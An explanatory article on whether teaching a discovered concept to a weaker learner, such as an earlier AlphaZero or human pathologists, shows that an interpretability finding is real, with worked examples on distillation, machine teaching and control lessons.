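# Teachability to a weaker learner as a test of explanation quality

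## What an interpretability finding claims, and what a learner is asked to do

Interpretability research studies which properties of an input a trained neural network detects and how the network uses them to produce an answer. Researchers regularly report finding a concept inside a network, but these reports are hard to check because nobody has a list of the network's concepts to compare them with. One proposed check is to teach the concept to a learner that lacks it, either a weaker network or a person, and test whether the learner then does better on new cases.

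Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" that can be taught to another agent and help that agent with a task. In their example, someone who has learned what a beak is can use that knowledge to tell birds from other animals. How much a successful lesson proves about the network depends on what the researchers claimed to have found and what the learner had to do to pass.

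### Activations, concept vectors and explanations

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called its activations. Researchers can treat a list of *d* activations as a vector in *d*-dimensional space and ask what the directions in that space represent. Many assume that concepts correspond to directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with activations for the Matterhorn, which reach far along directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn" itself.

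A concept vector is a direction in a network's activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a simple way to make one. A researcher collects photos of striped objects and random photos, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the direction at right angles to it is the concept vector for stripes. Multiplying a new photo's activations by this vector, number by number, and adding up the results gives a concept score, which should be high for a zebra and low for a plain wall.

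That recipe needs a concept that someone has already named. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that learn a large set of directions without named concepts and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. Someone then has to look at the inputs that score high on each direction and guess what they share. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge. The survey also lists concepts that no single direction captures, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

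People outside the laboratory usually see explanations rather than concept vectors. A common form is attribution, which highlights words in the input. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that rates a film review as negative, where the method might highlight "poorly acted" and "slow-moving". The paper also compares the top tenth of words that seven such methods picked out in the same sentiment task. One pair of methods shared 49% of its choices and no other pair shared more than 30%, so the methods cannot all be giving a complete explanation of the same network.

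An interpretability finding can also present a concept through examples. A prototype is an input that strongly expresses a concept, which makes it useful for teaching that concept. For concepts that show in a single chess position, Schut and colleagues used the 2.5% of positions with the highest concept scores as prototypes. In one of these, most players would capture with a rook, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, moves its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The learner is given the position and the move, and has to work out the idea.

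Language models can also write explanations in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt. A user can give it three activation vectors from a film review and ask a question about them in plain words. In a related design, the natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation vector in words and a second model rebuilds the vector from the description. The descriptions are easy to read, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that some make false statements about the text the vector came from, and that further training does not make these errors less common.

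### Four claims inside one finding

A sentence such as "the network relies on X" makes several claims at once, and the evidence often supports only some of them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that a reader could take about half of them to assert more than the method had shown. They attributed this more to loose vocabulary in a young field than to unreliable results.

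A medical case shows how one of these claims can be true when another is false. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a network that produces a risk score from bowel cancer patients' tissue slides. They then searched for visible features associated with high scores, and found the strongest association with small clusters of tumour cells next to fat. Suppose someone sums this up as "the network relies on tumour cells next to fat".

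The pattern claim is that patients with such tumours do worse, which one could test with a microscope and hospital records, without the network. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled seven groups of patients, 5,932 people in all, and found that those whose tumours touched fat died of the cancer at about 1.77 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for other risk factors. For deaths from any cause the ratio was 1.53. The pattern looks solid here, but it could have been an accident of one hospital's slides, for instance if surgeons there happened to remove more fat along with the worst tumours. In that case the network might still encode the feature and base its scores on it, and the description of the feature might be accurate, but the feature would not predict outcomes for patients elsewhere.

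The presence claim is that the network's activations encode the feature. The evidence for this is indirect. Wulczyn and colleagues obtained their features by grouping image patches according to the activations of a separate network that compares images for similarity. They then used regression to relate the amount of each feature in a case to the survival network's risk score. All 200 features together accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation in scores. This is a strong statistical link, but it relates the outputs of one network to groupings derived from another. The survival network might respond to irregular growth at the tumour's edge, which Wulczyn and colleagues say resembles their feature, without encoding fat at all. In that case the pattern would still hold and the words would still fit the image patches, but the use claim would be false, because a network cannot use an encoding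 it lacks. The four claims are therefore not fully independent.

The use claim is that the network's outputs depend on the encoding. Activations can carry information that later layers do not use. For example, a network might encode fat along with everything else on the slide but compute its risk score from how abnormal the cells look. Joshi and colleagues list this among the field's common gaps, since a classifier that reads a concept off the activations does not show that the network computes with it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same point about features that have a good description in words. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Harding counts a pattern of activations as a representation only if, among other conditions, the system uses the information to perform its task. *Deep learning‐based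 H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* reports, using data from more than 4,000 patients, that tumours touching fat are more common in the group that a network rates as high-risk. This association would also appear if the network used some other property that accompanies contact with fat. A causal test, in which researchers change the encoding and observe the output, gives much more direct evidence of use.

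The description claim is that the words or examples offered match what the network encodes. "Next to fat" could mean near it or touching it, and the difference may matter. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, reviewed 175 of the published image patches and found contact between tumour and fat in 66.9% of them. In the others, connective tissue, inflammation or mucus often lay in between. They also examined 138 tumours without contact, of which 45 had tumour cells near fat, and found no significant difference in survival between those 45 and the rest. With so few cases, they could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the evidence for a link with survival is stronger for touching fat than for being near it. Survival data cannot show which of the two the network encodes. If it encodes contact,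 then "near fat" misdescribes an encoding that may well be present, in use and tied to a real pattern.

Describing a feature in the wrong terms can also hide how a network encodes it. Lee and colleagues retell the case of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Classifiers that read white and black stones from its activations reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers labeled the stones "my" and "your" instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

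Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat a feature's description as a hypothesis. They consider a label's fit to a few chosen examples weak evidence that the label is correct. They want it to predict which unseen inputs will activate the feature and which near misses will not. For claims about mechanism, they ask for different evidence, starting with targeted interventions.

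### Teacher, student and the distance between them

In a teaching test the model under study is the teacher, and the learner, usually another network, is the student. Distillation means training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Those outputs are often probabilities, such as the chance a chess network gives to each legal move, and training needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With *t* for the teacher's probabilities and *s* for the student's, it is the sum over all outcomes *i*:

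KL(*t*, *s*) = Σ *t*(*i*) · ln( *t*(*i*) / *s*(*i*) )

In a position with two possible moves, the teacher might give move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to 0.026. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

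Researchers may train on the divergence but report a coarser measure, how often the student's favourite move is also the teacher's. The two measures don't always change together. When a student raises its probability for move A from 0.45 to 0.55, it starts to agree with the teacher, although its divergence only drops from 0.258 to 0.138. Raising the probability further to 0.8, matching the teacher, removes the remaining divergence but doesn't change the agreement count.

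Agreement on the training examples would prove little, since a student can memorise them. Researchers therefore set some cases aside before teaching begins and test only on these held-out cases. Even then, the student may improve for reasons unrelated to the finding. A weak chess player, for example, improves after studying almost any set of strong moves. Researchers can account for this with control teaching, which is the same amount of teaching with the finding removed. Schut and colleagues trained their student on random positions from AlphaZero's own games for comparison. Suppose a student starts at 20% agreement and reaches 50% after lessons with prototypes, but 35% after lessons with random positions. The choice of prototypes would then account for 15 of the 30 points gained.

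When a finding consists of an explanation for each example, the natural baseline is the same examples without explanations. Pruthi and colleagues compare this test to graduate admissions. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions, then tries to predict future decisions. The committee's comments are useful if they improve those predictions. The score is simulation accuracy, the share of unseen cases in which the student gives the same answer as the teacher. The student has to match the teacher even when the teacher is wrong, for example by rating a glowing review as negative.

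### Three tests

When the learner is a network, researchers choose one that performs worse than the teacher, measure how often it agrees with the teacher on held-out cases, train it, and measure agreement again. The finding can be used to choose the training examples, as it was when Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to an earlier version of the program. It can also be given as extra information with each example. Pruthi and colleagues did this with highlighted words, which their student had during training but not during the test. Both designs measure how much closer the student's outputs come to the teacher's on new cases, compared with a student that wasn't given the finding. Neither measures how the student or the teacher arrives at those outputs.

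The student can also be a person. People solve problems unaided, study prototypes or explanations, and then solve new problems unaided; the improvement is human uplift. The answer key determines what uplift measures. Schut and colleagues gave four chess grandmasters credit for finding AlphaZero's moves, so the key was the teacher's own choice of move. The key can also come from outside the model. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) had two pathologists learn the tumour–fat feature from example patches, and checked their scoring of 258 cases against how long the patients lived. This kind of key tests the pattern claim, and a person could pass without referring to the network again.

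In a simulatability test, the learner is a simulator, a person or language model that reads the explanation and predicts the teacher's output. A language model needs no retraining for this, because the explanation is in its prompt. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give the model sample inputs with the teacher's predictions and the explanations, then ask it to predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs that come without explanations. Simulatability is the gain in simulation accuracy over a matching prompt without the explanations, so it measures how much the explanations help the simulator predict the teacher's answers. The simulator need not be weaker than the teacher. A modern language model can classify film reviews well by itself, so it will agree with any competent review classifier most of the time, whatever the explanation contains.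 Poché and colleagues therefore draw half their test cases from the teacher's mistakes, so that a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score only 50%.

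## The argument from successful learning to a real finding

If teaching a concept to another agent helps that agent with a task, Schut and colleagues reason, then the concept is self-contained and useful. With held-out cases and control teaching added as safeguards, the argument runs as follows:

1. The learner lacked the concept before the lessons.
2. Researchers taught it only with material that the finding selected.
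3. It then did better on cases it had not seen.
4. It improved more than a similar learner did under control teaching.
5. The best explanation of the difference is that the finding picks out a real unit of knowledge, which one agent can pass to another.

An experimenter can check the first four premises, at least roughly. The fifth is an inference, and its strength depends on how many other explanations the experiment rules out.

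### Checking the premises

Researchers usually infer that a learner lacks a concept from its poor results. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the chess study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) chose as the student the latest saved version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of test positions. A score that low shows that the student plays differently, but not that it lacks the concept. The student might already encode the concept but give it too little weight when choosing a move. The lessons would then have changed how the student uses the concept without transferring any knowledge from the teacher. This may not matter to someone who only wants a stronger player.

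It is hard to ensure that a student learns only from the finding's material. In a chess lesson, the concept vector selects the position and AlphaZero supplies its probabilities for the possible moves. Those probabilities contain a lot of chess knowledge, so a student could learn from them even if the concept vector were worthless. Students also sometimes pick up a teacher's traits from data that has no visible connection to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

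A student can also improve by learning from an untrained teacher. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) used image networks with random weights as teachers and trained students to match their outputs on ordinary photographs. To measure how useful each network's activations were, they trained a linear classifier on them to recognise ten kinds of object. The classifier reached 46.0% accuracy with the student's activations, 35.5% with the teacher's and 39.0% with the raw pixels. These students started with almost the same weights as their teachers, but students that started with different weights improved too. The gain can only have come from the photographs and the training process, and it was much smaller when the researchers trained students on random inputs instead. The experiment did not measure agreement with the teacher, so it is not a teachability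 test, but it shows why a student's improvement alone proves little about the teacher.

Held-out cases rule out memorisation. In the chess study, though, the researchers randomly split one set of prototypes into lessons and test, so the same concept vector selected both. If the vector happened to pick out mostly rook endgames, a student that studied AlphaZero's moves in fifty of them would probably do better in the next fifty, whatever the researchers believed the vector represented.

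It will probably also beat a control student that studied random positions, few of which were rook endgames. That comparison shows what a student gains from strong play in general, but not what it gains from practising on any group of similar positions. To measure that, the control student must study positions selected by the same procedure using an arbitrary vector. Schut and colleagues write that a random vector would bring no improvement, but the learning curves in their article compare prototypes with random positions.

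If an experiment meets all these conditions, the student's score supports a restricted form of the pattern claim: the chosen positions share a regularity that helps a learner predict AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. This holds whoever chose the positions. If a chess coach who had never looked inside AlphaZero happened to pick exactly the positions that the concept vector picked, the student would get the same lessons and end with the same score. Because AlphaZero plays better than any person, a regularity in its moves is usually good evidence about chess too, although a teacher that made systematic errors would pass those on just as well.

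The argument supports the other claims much less. Evidence for the presence claim comes from the selection step, in which a calculation on AlphaZero's activations separated these positions from the rest. The student's progress adds only that the group is worth studying. The use claim gets indirect support at best, since networks encode information they do not use. The lessons do not test the description claim, because the student receives the examples but not the words researchers attach to them.

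### Two examples or a thousand

Machine teaching, a branch of learning theory, studies how a teacher who knows the right answer should choose examples for a learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces the field with the example of a threshold on a line. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input is positive if it is at or above a threshold θ. Let θ be 0.3. The learner knows that a threshold exists and keeps track of every value that fits the examples so far.

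With *n* random examples, the average gap between neighbours is about 1/*n*. The threshold lies in the gap between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, so the learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Reaching an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that can choose its own questions halves the remaining range with each answer, so ten answers are enough. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, say 0.2995 labelled negative and 0.3005 labelled positive. For an error of one millionth, random sampling would need about a million examples, while the teacher would still need only two, placed closer together.

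The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples that leaves it as the only rule the learner can still believe. If thresholds come only in thousandths, the two examples above leave only 0.300, so the teaching dimension is 2. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) points out that the teaching dimension for this learner is infinite if θ can be any real number, because any finite set of examples leaves a range of thresholds possible.

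Most modern learners pick one rule by optimisation instead of keeping a list of surviving rules. For example, a support vector machine puts its boundary halfway between the closest examples of opposite kinds. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) notes that two examples at equal distances from the threshold, however far apart, are enough to teach such a learner the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, the examples 0.1 and 0.5 are enough. The same pair would leave a learner that keeps every surviving rule unsure about 40% of the line.

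A lesson can even consist of a false example. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the slope θ in *y* = θ*x*. Let the true slope be 1, and let the teacher present the single example *x* = 1, *y* = 2, which is not on the true line. An ordinary least-squares learner fits it exactly and concludes that the slope is 2. Ridge regression pulls its estimates towards zero and calculates

θ = *xy* / (*x*² + λ)

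where λ sets the strength of the pull. With λ = 1 the estimate is 2/2 = 1, which is correct. With λ = 2 it is 2/3. So the false example teaches the truth to one of the three learners and errors to the other two. The teacher chose it for the learner with λ = 1, and someone who saw only that learner's final answer would have no reason to suspect the example.

All this assumes that the teacher knows how the learner works. With a black-box learner, the teacher knows neither its candidate rules nor its learning method. A teacher who also cannot interact with the learner can do no better than give it random examples, in the sense that no other way of choosing offers a better guarantee across all possible learners. Suppose the teacher picks 50 examples from a large pool by some fixed method. Some possible learner is undecided between the true rule and a rival that agrees with it on only those 50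 examples, so the examples don't help it choose. Random choice avoids this problem, because a rival that is wrong on a tenth of the pool has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of fitting all 50 examples.

*Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) makes a similar point about learners that imitate demonstrations under constraints of their own. A teacher that does not know the constraints and gets no feedback can generally do no better than one that ignores them. Interacting with the learner helps. *Time-Constrained Learning* (Filho, Laber and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that tracks a black-box learner's errors and gives more weight to those cases. In earlier experiments, the method needed significantly fewer examples than random teaching to reach a given accuracy, but Filho and colleagues found that it did worse than random sampling when computing time was the limit.

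The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a fixed selection may still suit one particular student very well. Prototypes that beat random positions for that student might not do so for another. Interaction can also enter an experiment unnoticed. Schut and colleagues keep only the concepts that their student manages to learn. This is a sensible way to find useful lessons, but it partly selects for concepts that suit this student.

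### Teaching with an arbitrary direction

A thought experiment shows that something can be easy to learn without being part of how the model works. Suppose a network names the animal in a photograph, and its later layers ignore one direction in its activation space, so moving the activations along that direction doesn't change the output. We score a large set of photographs on this direction and label the top half A and the rest B. The scores happen to rise with the brightness of the picture.

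A second network trained on a few hundred of the labeled photographs will soon sort new ones correctly, because image networks learn to detect brightness very easily. It did not know the rule beforehand and learned only from examples labeled using the direction. A control student trained on shuffled labels stays near 50% accuracy. The experiment meets the first four premises, yet the direction plays no part in how the first network recognises animals. The student has learned a real fact about photographs, but it would be false to claim that the first network relies on it.

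A different rule could label a photograph A if the sum of all its pixel values is even. This rule has no exceptions, but an ordinary image network would almost certainly stay at 50% accuracy on new photographs. This is because changing a single pixel by one step flips the label, while such networks tend to give similar answers to similar pictures.

The two cases differ in the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others when the examples allow many. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) measures this tendency by repeatedly training a model on small synthetic datasets that fit a candidate theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, and checking whether the functions it learns are consistent with that theory. The experiment has much the same form as a teachability test, but its result counts as evidence about the learner. A teachability score mixes evidence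 about the concept with evidence about the learner, because it rises both when the concept is real and when the learner's bias favors it.

In the chess tests the concept vector selects positions but does not supply the answers, so an ignored direction would help less there than in the photograph example. It could still help if the positions it selected resembled one another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured how often arbitrary directions in a language model select inputs that have something in common. They scored about 625,000 sentences from four collections on individual neurons and on random directions in the model's final layer, then took the ten highest-scoring sentences from one collection at a time. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or randomly drawn. Both found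 one in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences.

The patterns often changed with the collection of sentences. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia described historical events and included their dates. A student taught with the Quora sentences would probably do well on held-out Quora sentences and badly on the ones from Wikipedia. Test cases from a different source would therefore make a teachability test considerably harder to pass by accident. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to the model placing similar sentences close together, so that the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of related ones. However, the model may still use a random direction, and their study did not test whether it does.

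Random components also do well on newer measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which some parts kept their random starting values or stayed close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against the fully trained ones' 0.90 on an automated measure of how interpretable their features were, 0.69 against 0.72 on how well single features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted changes to the model's behaviour. One of these versions is not quite random, because it lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees during training. A direction that starts out unrelated to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it (1 would be a perfect match). Still, the scores are so close that a high score means little without a random version to compare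 it with.

None of these studies taught anything to a student, so how often arbitrary directions would pass a teachability test remains unknown. The last step of the argument depends heavily on that rate. Suppose that 90% of real concepts pass. If 60% of arbitrary directions also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a concept is real by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6). If 5% of them pass, the factor is 18 (0.9/0.05).

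### Private codes

Teacher and student can also communicate through examples that make no sense to anyone else. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) studies pairs of neural networks in which the teacher picks examples of a concept and the student guesses the concept. The usual procedure, joint training, changes both networks together to make the guesses more accurate, but it doesn't reward examples for resembling the concept. The teacher could show a giraffe for "dog" and a hippo for "Siamese cat", and the student would guess correctly if it had learned the same code. OpenAI's short account of the work, *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018), adds a case in which the student learns the exact dimensions of a rectangle from two dots that look random to a person.

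Theorists of teaching had met this problem before and called it collusion, or a coding trick. In an extreme version that Zhu and colleagues describe, the teacher and student agree on a numbered list of concepts and a numbered list of examples. The teacher conveys concept 17 by showing example 17, whatever its label. Every concept on the list therefore has a teaching dimension of 1, even though the examples don't describe the concepts.

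Milli and colleagues avoid private codes by training the networks one after the other. The student first learns from random but genuine examples of each concept. The researchers then fix its weights and train the teacher to choose the examples that best lead the student to the right answer. Because the student has already learned to associate the concept "dog" with pictures of dogs, a giraffe would mislead it, so the teacher has to choose examples that fit what the student has learned.

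One of their tasks used simple images that differed in size, colour, shape and border. To teach "red" with two examples, a sensible teacher shows images that share nothing else, such as a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. The teacher that trained second chose such pairs 87% of the time. Random choice produced them 36% of the time, and jointly trained teachers never chose them. In a task with animal categories, the sensible choice for "ape" is two rather different apes, such as an orangutan and a siamang. The teacher that trained second always chose this way, while jointly trained teachers did so at most 20% of the time.

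Eighty people also took the image lessons. Each saw two examples per concept and then classified four new images. Those given the teacher's examples got 76% right, compared with 71% for those given random examples. The gain was small, but the people had no chance to agree on a code with the network, so it must come from something in the examples that people can also use.

The student in the chess study was also fixed before its lessons began, which rules out a code that both sides develop together. Fixing the student does not always prevent a private code, though. *Dataset Distillation* (2018) describes images that researchers optimised to train a network with one particular set of starting weights. These images often looked like random noise and worked poorly for networks that started differently. When the researchers optimised images for many random starts at once, the images also worked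 for new starts and often showed recognisable features of each category. Repeating a lesson with a second, separately trained student is therefore a good check for private codes. Using real chess positions rather than made-up inputs also leaves less room for private codes, although the choice of examples can itself carry information, as the numbered list shows.

### When the learner fails

Failure to learn does not show that a finding is false. In another experiment by Milli and colleagues, the concepts were real by construction, and most people still missed them. Each concept was a set of lines with two typical lengths. Sixty people saw two example lines per concept and then rated how likely five other lines were to belong. Those who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts right, compared with 8% for those who saw random examples, and the best participant got 70%. Many seem to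 have assumed that a concept has a single typical length, so they expected lines between the two examples to belong. The student network, whose training had prepared it for two lengths, learned the same concepts better.

A learner may also lack something that the lesson assumes. Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, models a learner as a set of concepts it already has and rules for which concepts unlock others. In one example, the learner starts with counting. Counting unlocks addition, addition unlocks arranging objects in rows and columns, and addition and arranging together unlock multiplication. A lesson on multiplication is noise to this learner until it has taken the earlier steps. For a fixed target, the chance of success is zero with two steps of teaching and one with three. Real networks learn more gradually, but the model shows how a short course could fail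 completely where a slightly longer one succeeds. The model applies equally to true theorems and common misconceptions, since only the prerequisites matter.

The choice of examples can also cause failure. Prototypes are extreme cases, so they give the learner little information about where a concept ends. If a teacher teaches the threshold of 0.3 using only inputs above 0.975, all of them positive, the learner cannot tell whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.9. This matters less in the chess tests, where the student has to learn what to play rather than which positions belong to the concept.

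A failed lesson can still be evidence that a concept isn't real. With the invented rates from before, 10% of real concepts fail and 40% of arbitrary ones do, so a failure divides the odds that the concept is real by four. But those rates depend on the student and the course of lessons. If the student lacks the prerequisites, real and arbitrary concepts might fail equally often, in which case a failure would not change the odds.

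## Teaching a discovered concept to an earlier version of the network

Schut and colleagues wanted to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that people do not yet know, so they could not start from labelled examples. They computed many candidate concept vectors and discarded most of them. They kept a candidate only if the positions it selected helped an earlier version of AlphaZero learn and if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

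### From lines of play to a concept vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The search then explores possible moves and replies. It favours moves with a high estimated value, but also gives a bonus to seldom-tried moves that the network gave a high probability (Schut, 2025, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*). AlphaZero then picks the line with the best prospects from the resulting tree of continuations.

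The researchers compare this preferred line with lines in the same tree that had lower estimates or fewer visits, leaving out pairs that were about equal. They assume AlphaZero prefers a line because it produces some concept, such as more active pieces, or avoids one, such as the loss of a piece. In the first case, positions along the preferred line should score higher on the concept than positions at the same depth in a rejected line.

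Let *z*⁺(*t*) be the activations of one layer for the position *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) the activations for the rejected line. The method looks for the vector *v* that solves this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every *t* up to *T*

*T* is the length of the line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. Keeping this sum small drives most entries to zero, so the vector depends on few activations. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. The conditions as printed also allow a vector of zeros, so a working version needs another condition, such as a minimum gap between the two scores.

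Suppose a layer had three activations and the lines were two moves long. The preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (2, 0, 1) after two. If the gap in score must be at least 1 after each move, both (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) meet the conditions. The method picks (0.5, 0, 0) because its entries add up to 0.5, while those of (0, 1, 1) add up to 2. The chosen vector gives weight only to the activation that differed after both moves.

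Schut and colleagues add more rejected lines, which branch off from the preferred line after one move, two moves and so on. Each adds conditions, which should reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts. But the conditions are still few compared with the 16,384 activations in each of the two layers they searched. A ten-move line compared with five rejected lines gives at most 50 conditions, and some vector will almost always meet them, even if AlphaZero preferred the line for a reason peculiar to that position. Schut and colleagues expect some or many of their vectors to be of this kind, or to represent concepts that people already know. Finding a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, so most of the evidence has to come from the filters.

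Both layers are near the end of the network, where the researchers expect more complex concepts and more influence on the choice of move. Late layers are a reasonable place to look for unfamiliar ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the early layers of a different chess network with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers could contain fewer human concepts, or they could encode the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

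To find positions that call for advanced knowledge, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 points in Elo, the standard rating for chess strength. The stronger version should score about 61% of the points in a match between them. The researchers kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions disagreed on the best move. In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in 3,974 such positions.

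### Four combinations of lesson and test

For each candidate vector, the researchers run AlphaZero's search on many other positions and keep those in which the preferred line outscores a rejected one at every step. They randomly divide these positions, called the concept's prototypes, into positions for teaching and positions for testing.

The student's agreement with the teacher over *n* test positions is

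agreement(*s*, *t*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[ top move of *s* in *xᵢ* = top move of *t* in *xᵢ* ]

The bracketed term counts 1 if the moves are the same and 0 if they differ. The student starts below 0.2. Training then adjusts its weights to reduce the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, added up over the lessons:

loss(*s*) = Σ KL( *t*(*xᵢ*), *s*(*xᵢ*) )

The probabilities come from the teacher's network without any search. A student can therefore match them perfectly and still miss a plan that only AlphaZero's search would find.

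Schut and colleagues tested the students taught with prototypes and the control students on new prototypes and new random positions. The table uses invented gains, in percentage points of agreement, to show how to read the four results.

| Lessons | Gain on the concept's positions | Gain on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Concept prototypes | 30 | 15 |
| Random positions | 12 | 8 |

Prototypes beat random lessons by 18 points on the concept's own positions. Some of that advantage may come from prototypes being better chess lessons in general. On random test positions, which help measure this general benefit, prototypes beat random lessons by 7 points. Subtracting 7 from 18 leaves 11 points as an estimate of what the student learned about this concept in particular.

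In the experiment, students taught with prototypes improved more on both kinds of test than students taught with random positions. This was true even on random test positions, where one would expect random lessons to work best because they match the test, so prototypes seem to teach more in general. One possible reason is that the method keeps positions in which one line came out clearly ahead in the search. Where several moves are equally good, the teacher's top choice is partly arbitrary and a student has less to learn from it. The researchers restricted the random positions to those with meaningful plans, which may have reduced this difference without removing it.

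A general benefit of this kind makes the prototypes useful teaching material, but it is poor evidence that each vector picks out a separate concept. Evidence for that has to come from the part of the gain specific to the concept, which is 11 points in the table. Schut and colleagues plot learning curves for all four combinations but do not calculate this difference. They say in the preprint, but not in the journal version, that the gains were smaller on random positions than on the concept's own positions. That would suggest some of the learning was specific to the concept, unless the random positions were harder to improve on.

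The prototypes of other concepts would make a better test set than random positions, because they are rich positions too. If a student taught one concept improved equally on the prototypes of an unrelated concept, it would have learned something more general than the first concept. An appendix to the preprint sets up this comparison with related and unrelated concepts, but the filter in the journal article does not depend on it.

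The two versions also describe the control lessons differently. The journal article calls them random samples from AlphaZero's games, but according to the preprint's appendix, Schut and colleagues selected control prototypes with a random vector, which would be a considerably stronger control.

### An early student and a narrow score

The learning curves in the journal article start from the version of AlphaZero saved after 16,000 training iterations. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students did as well on the concept's positions as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 more iterations of self-play. The comparison favours teaching by prototypes, though, because the finished AlphaZero supplied the answers, which it could do only after its full training.

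The figures also suggest that this student comes from an early stage of training, while the concepts are supposed to come from a late one. An early version lacks much ordinary chess knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts became readable from the network's activations at around the same time, when its knowledge of openings was also developing rapidly. A student that has not fully absorbed those concepts could improve a great deal from any set of complicated positions, without learning the advanced idea the vector is meant to represent. Choosing the latest version below 20% agreement reduces this problem but does not remove it. The version 75 Elo points weaker than its rival would make the test more demanding, because it already plays almost as well and disagrees with its rival in exactly the positions used for discovery.

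The teacher and student also share an architecture and much of their training history, so the lessons may teach the student what it would have learned anyway with more training. The result would be more general if the lessons also worked on a chess network with a different design and separate training.

Agreement is also a narrow measure of chess skill. In a position with two equally good moves, a student gets no credit for choosing the one that AlphaZero ranks second. A student may also agree more often on one concept's positions but play worse elsewhere and lose more games. Testing on random positions guards against this to some extent. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to test whether a person has grasped a machine's chess concept, which are to ask them to predict the concept's value on a new board and to check whether their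 Elo rating improves. The AlphaZero study instead tested how well its student predicted AlphaZero's moves, which the student could have done well without being able to tell which positions belonged to the concept.

### Choosing the winners after the test

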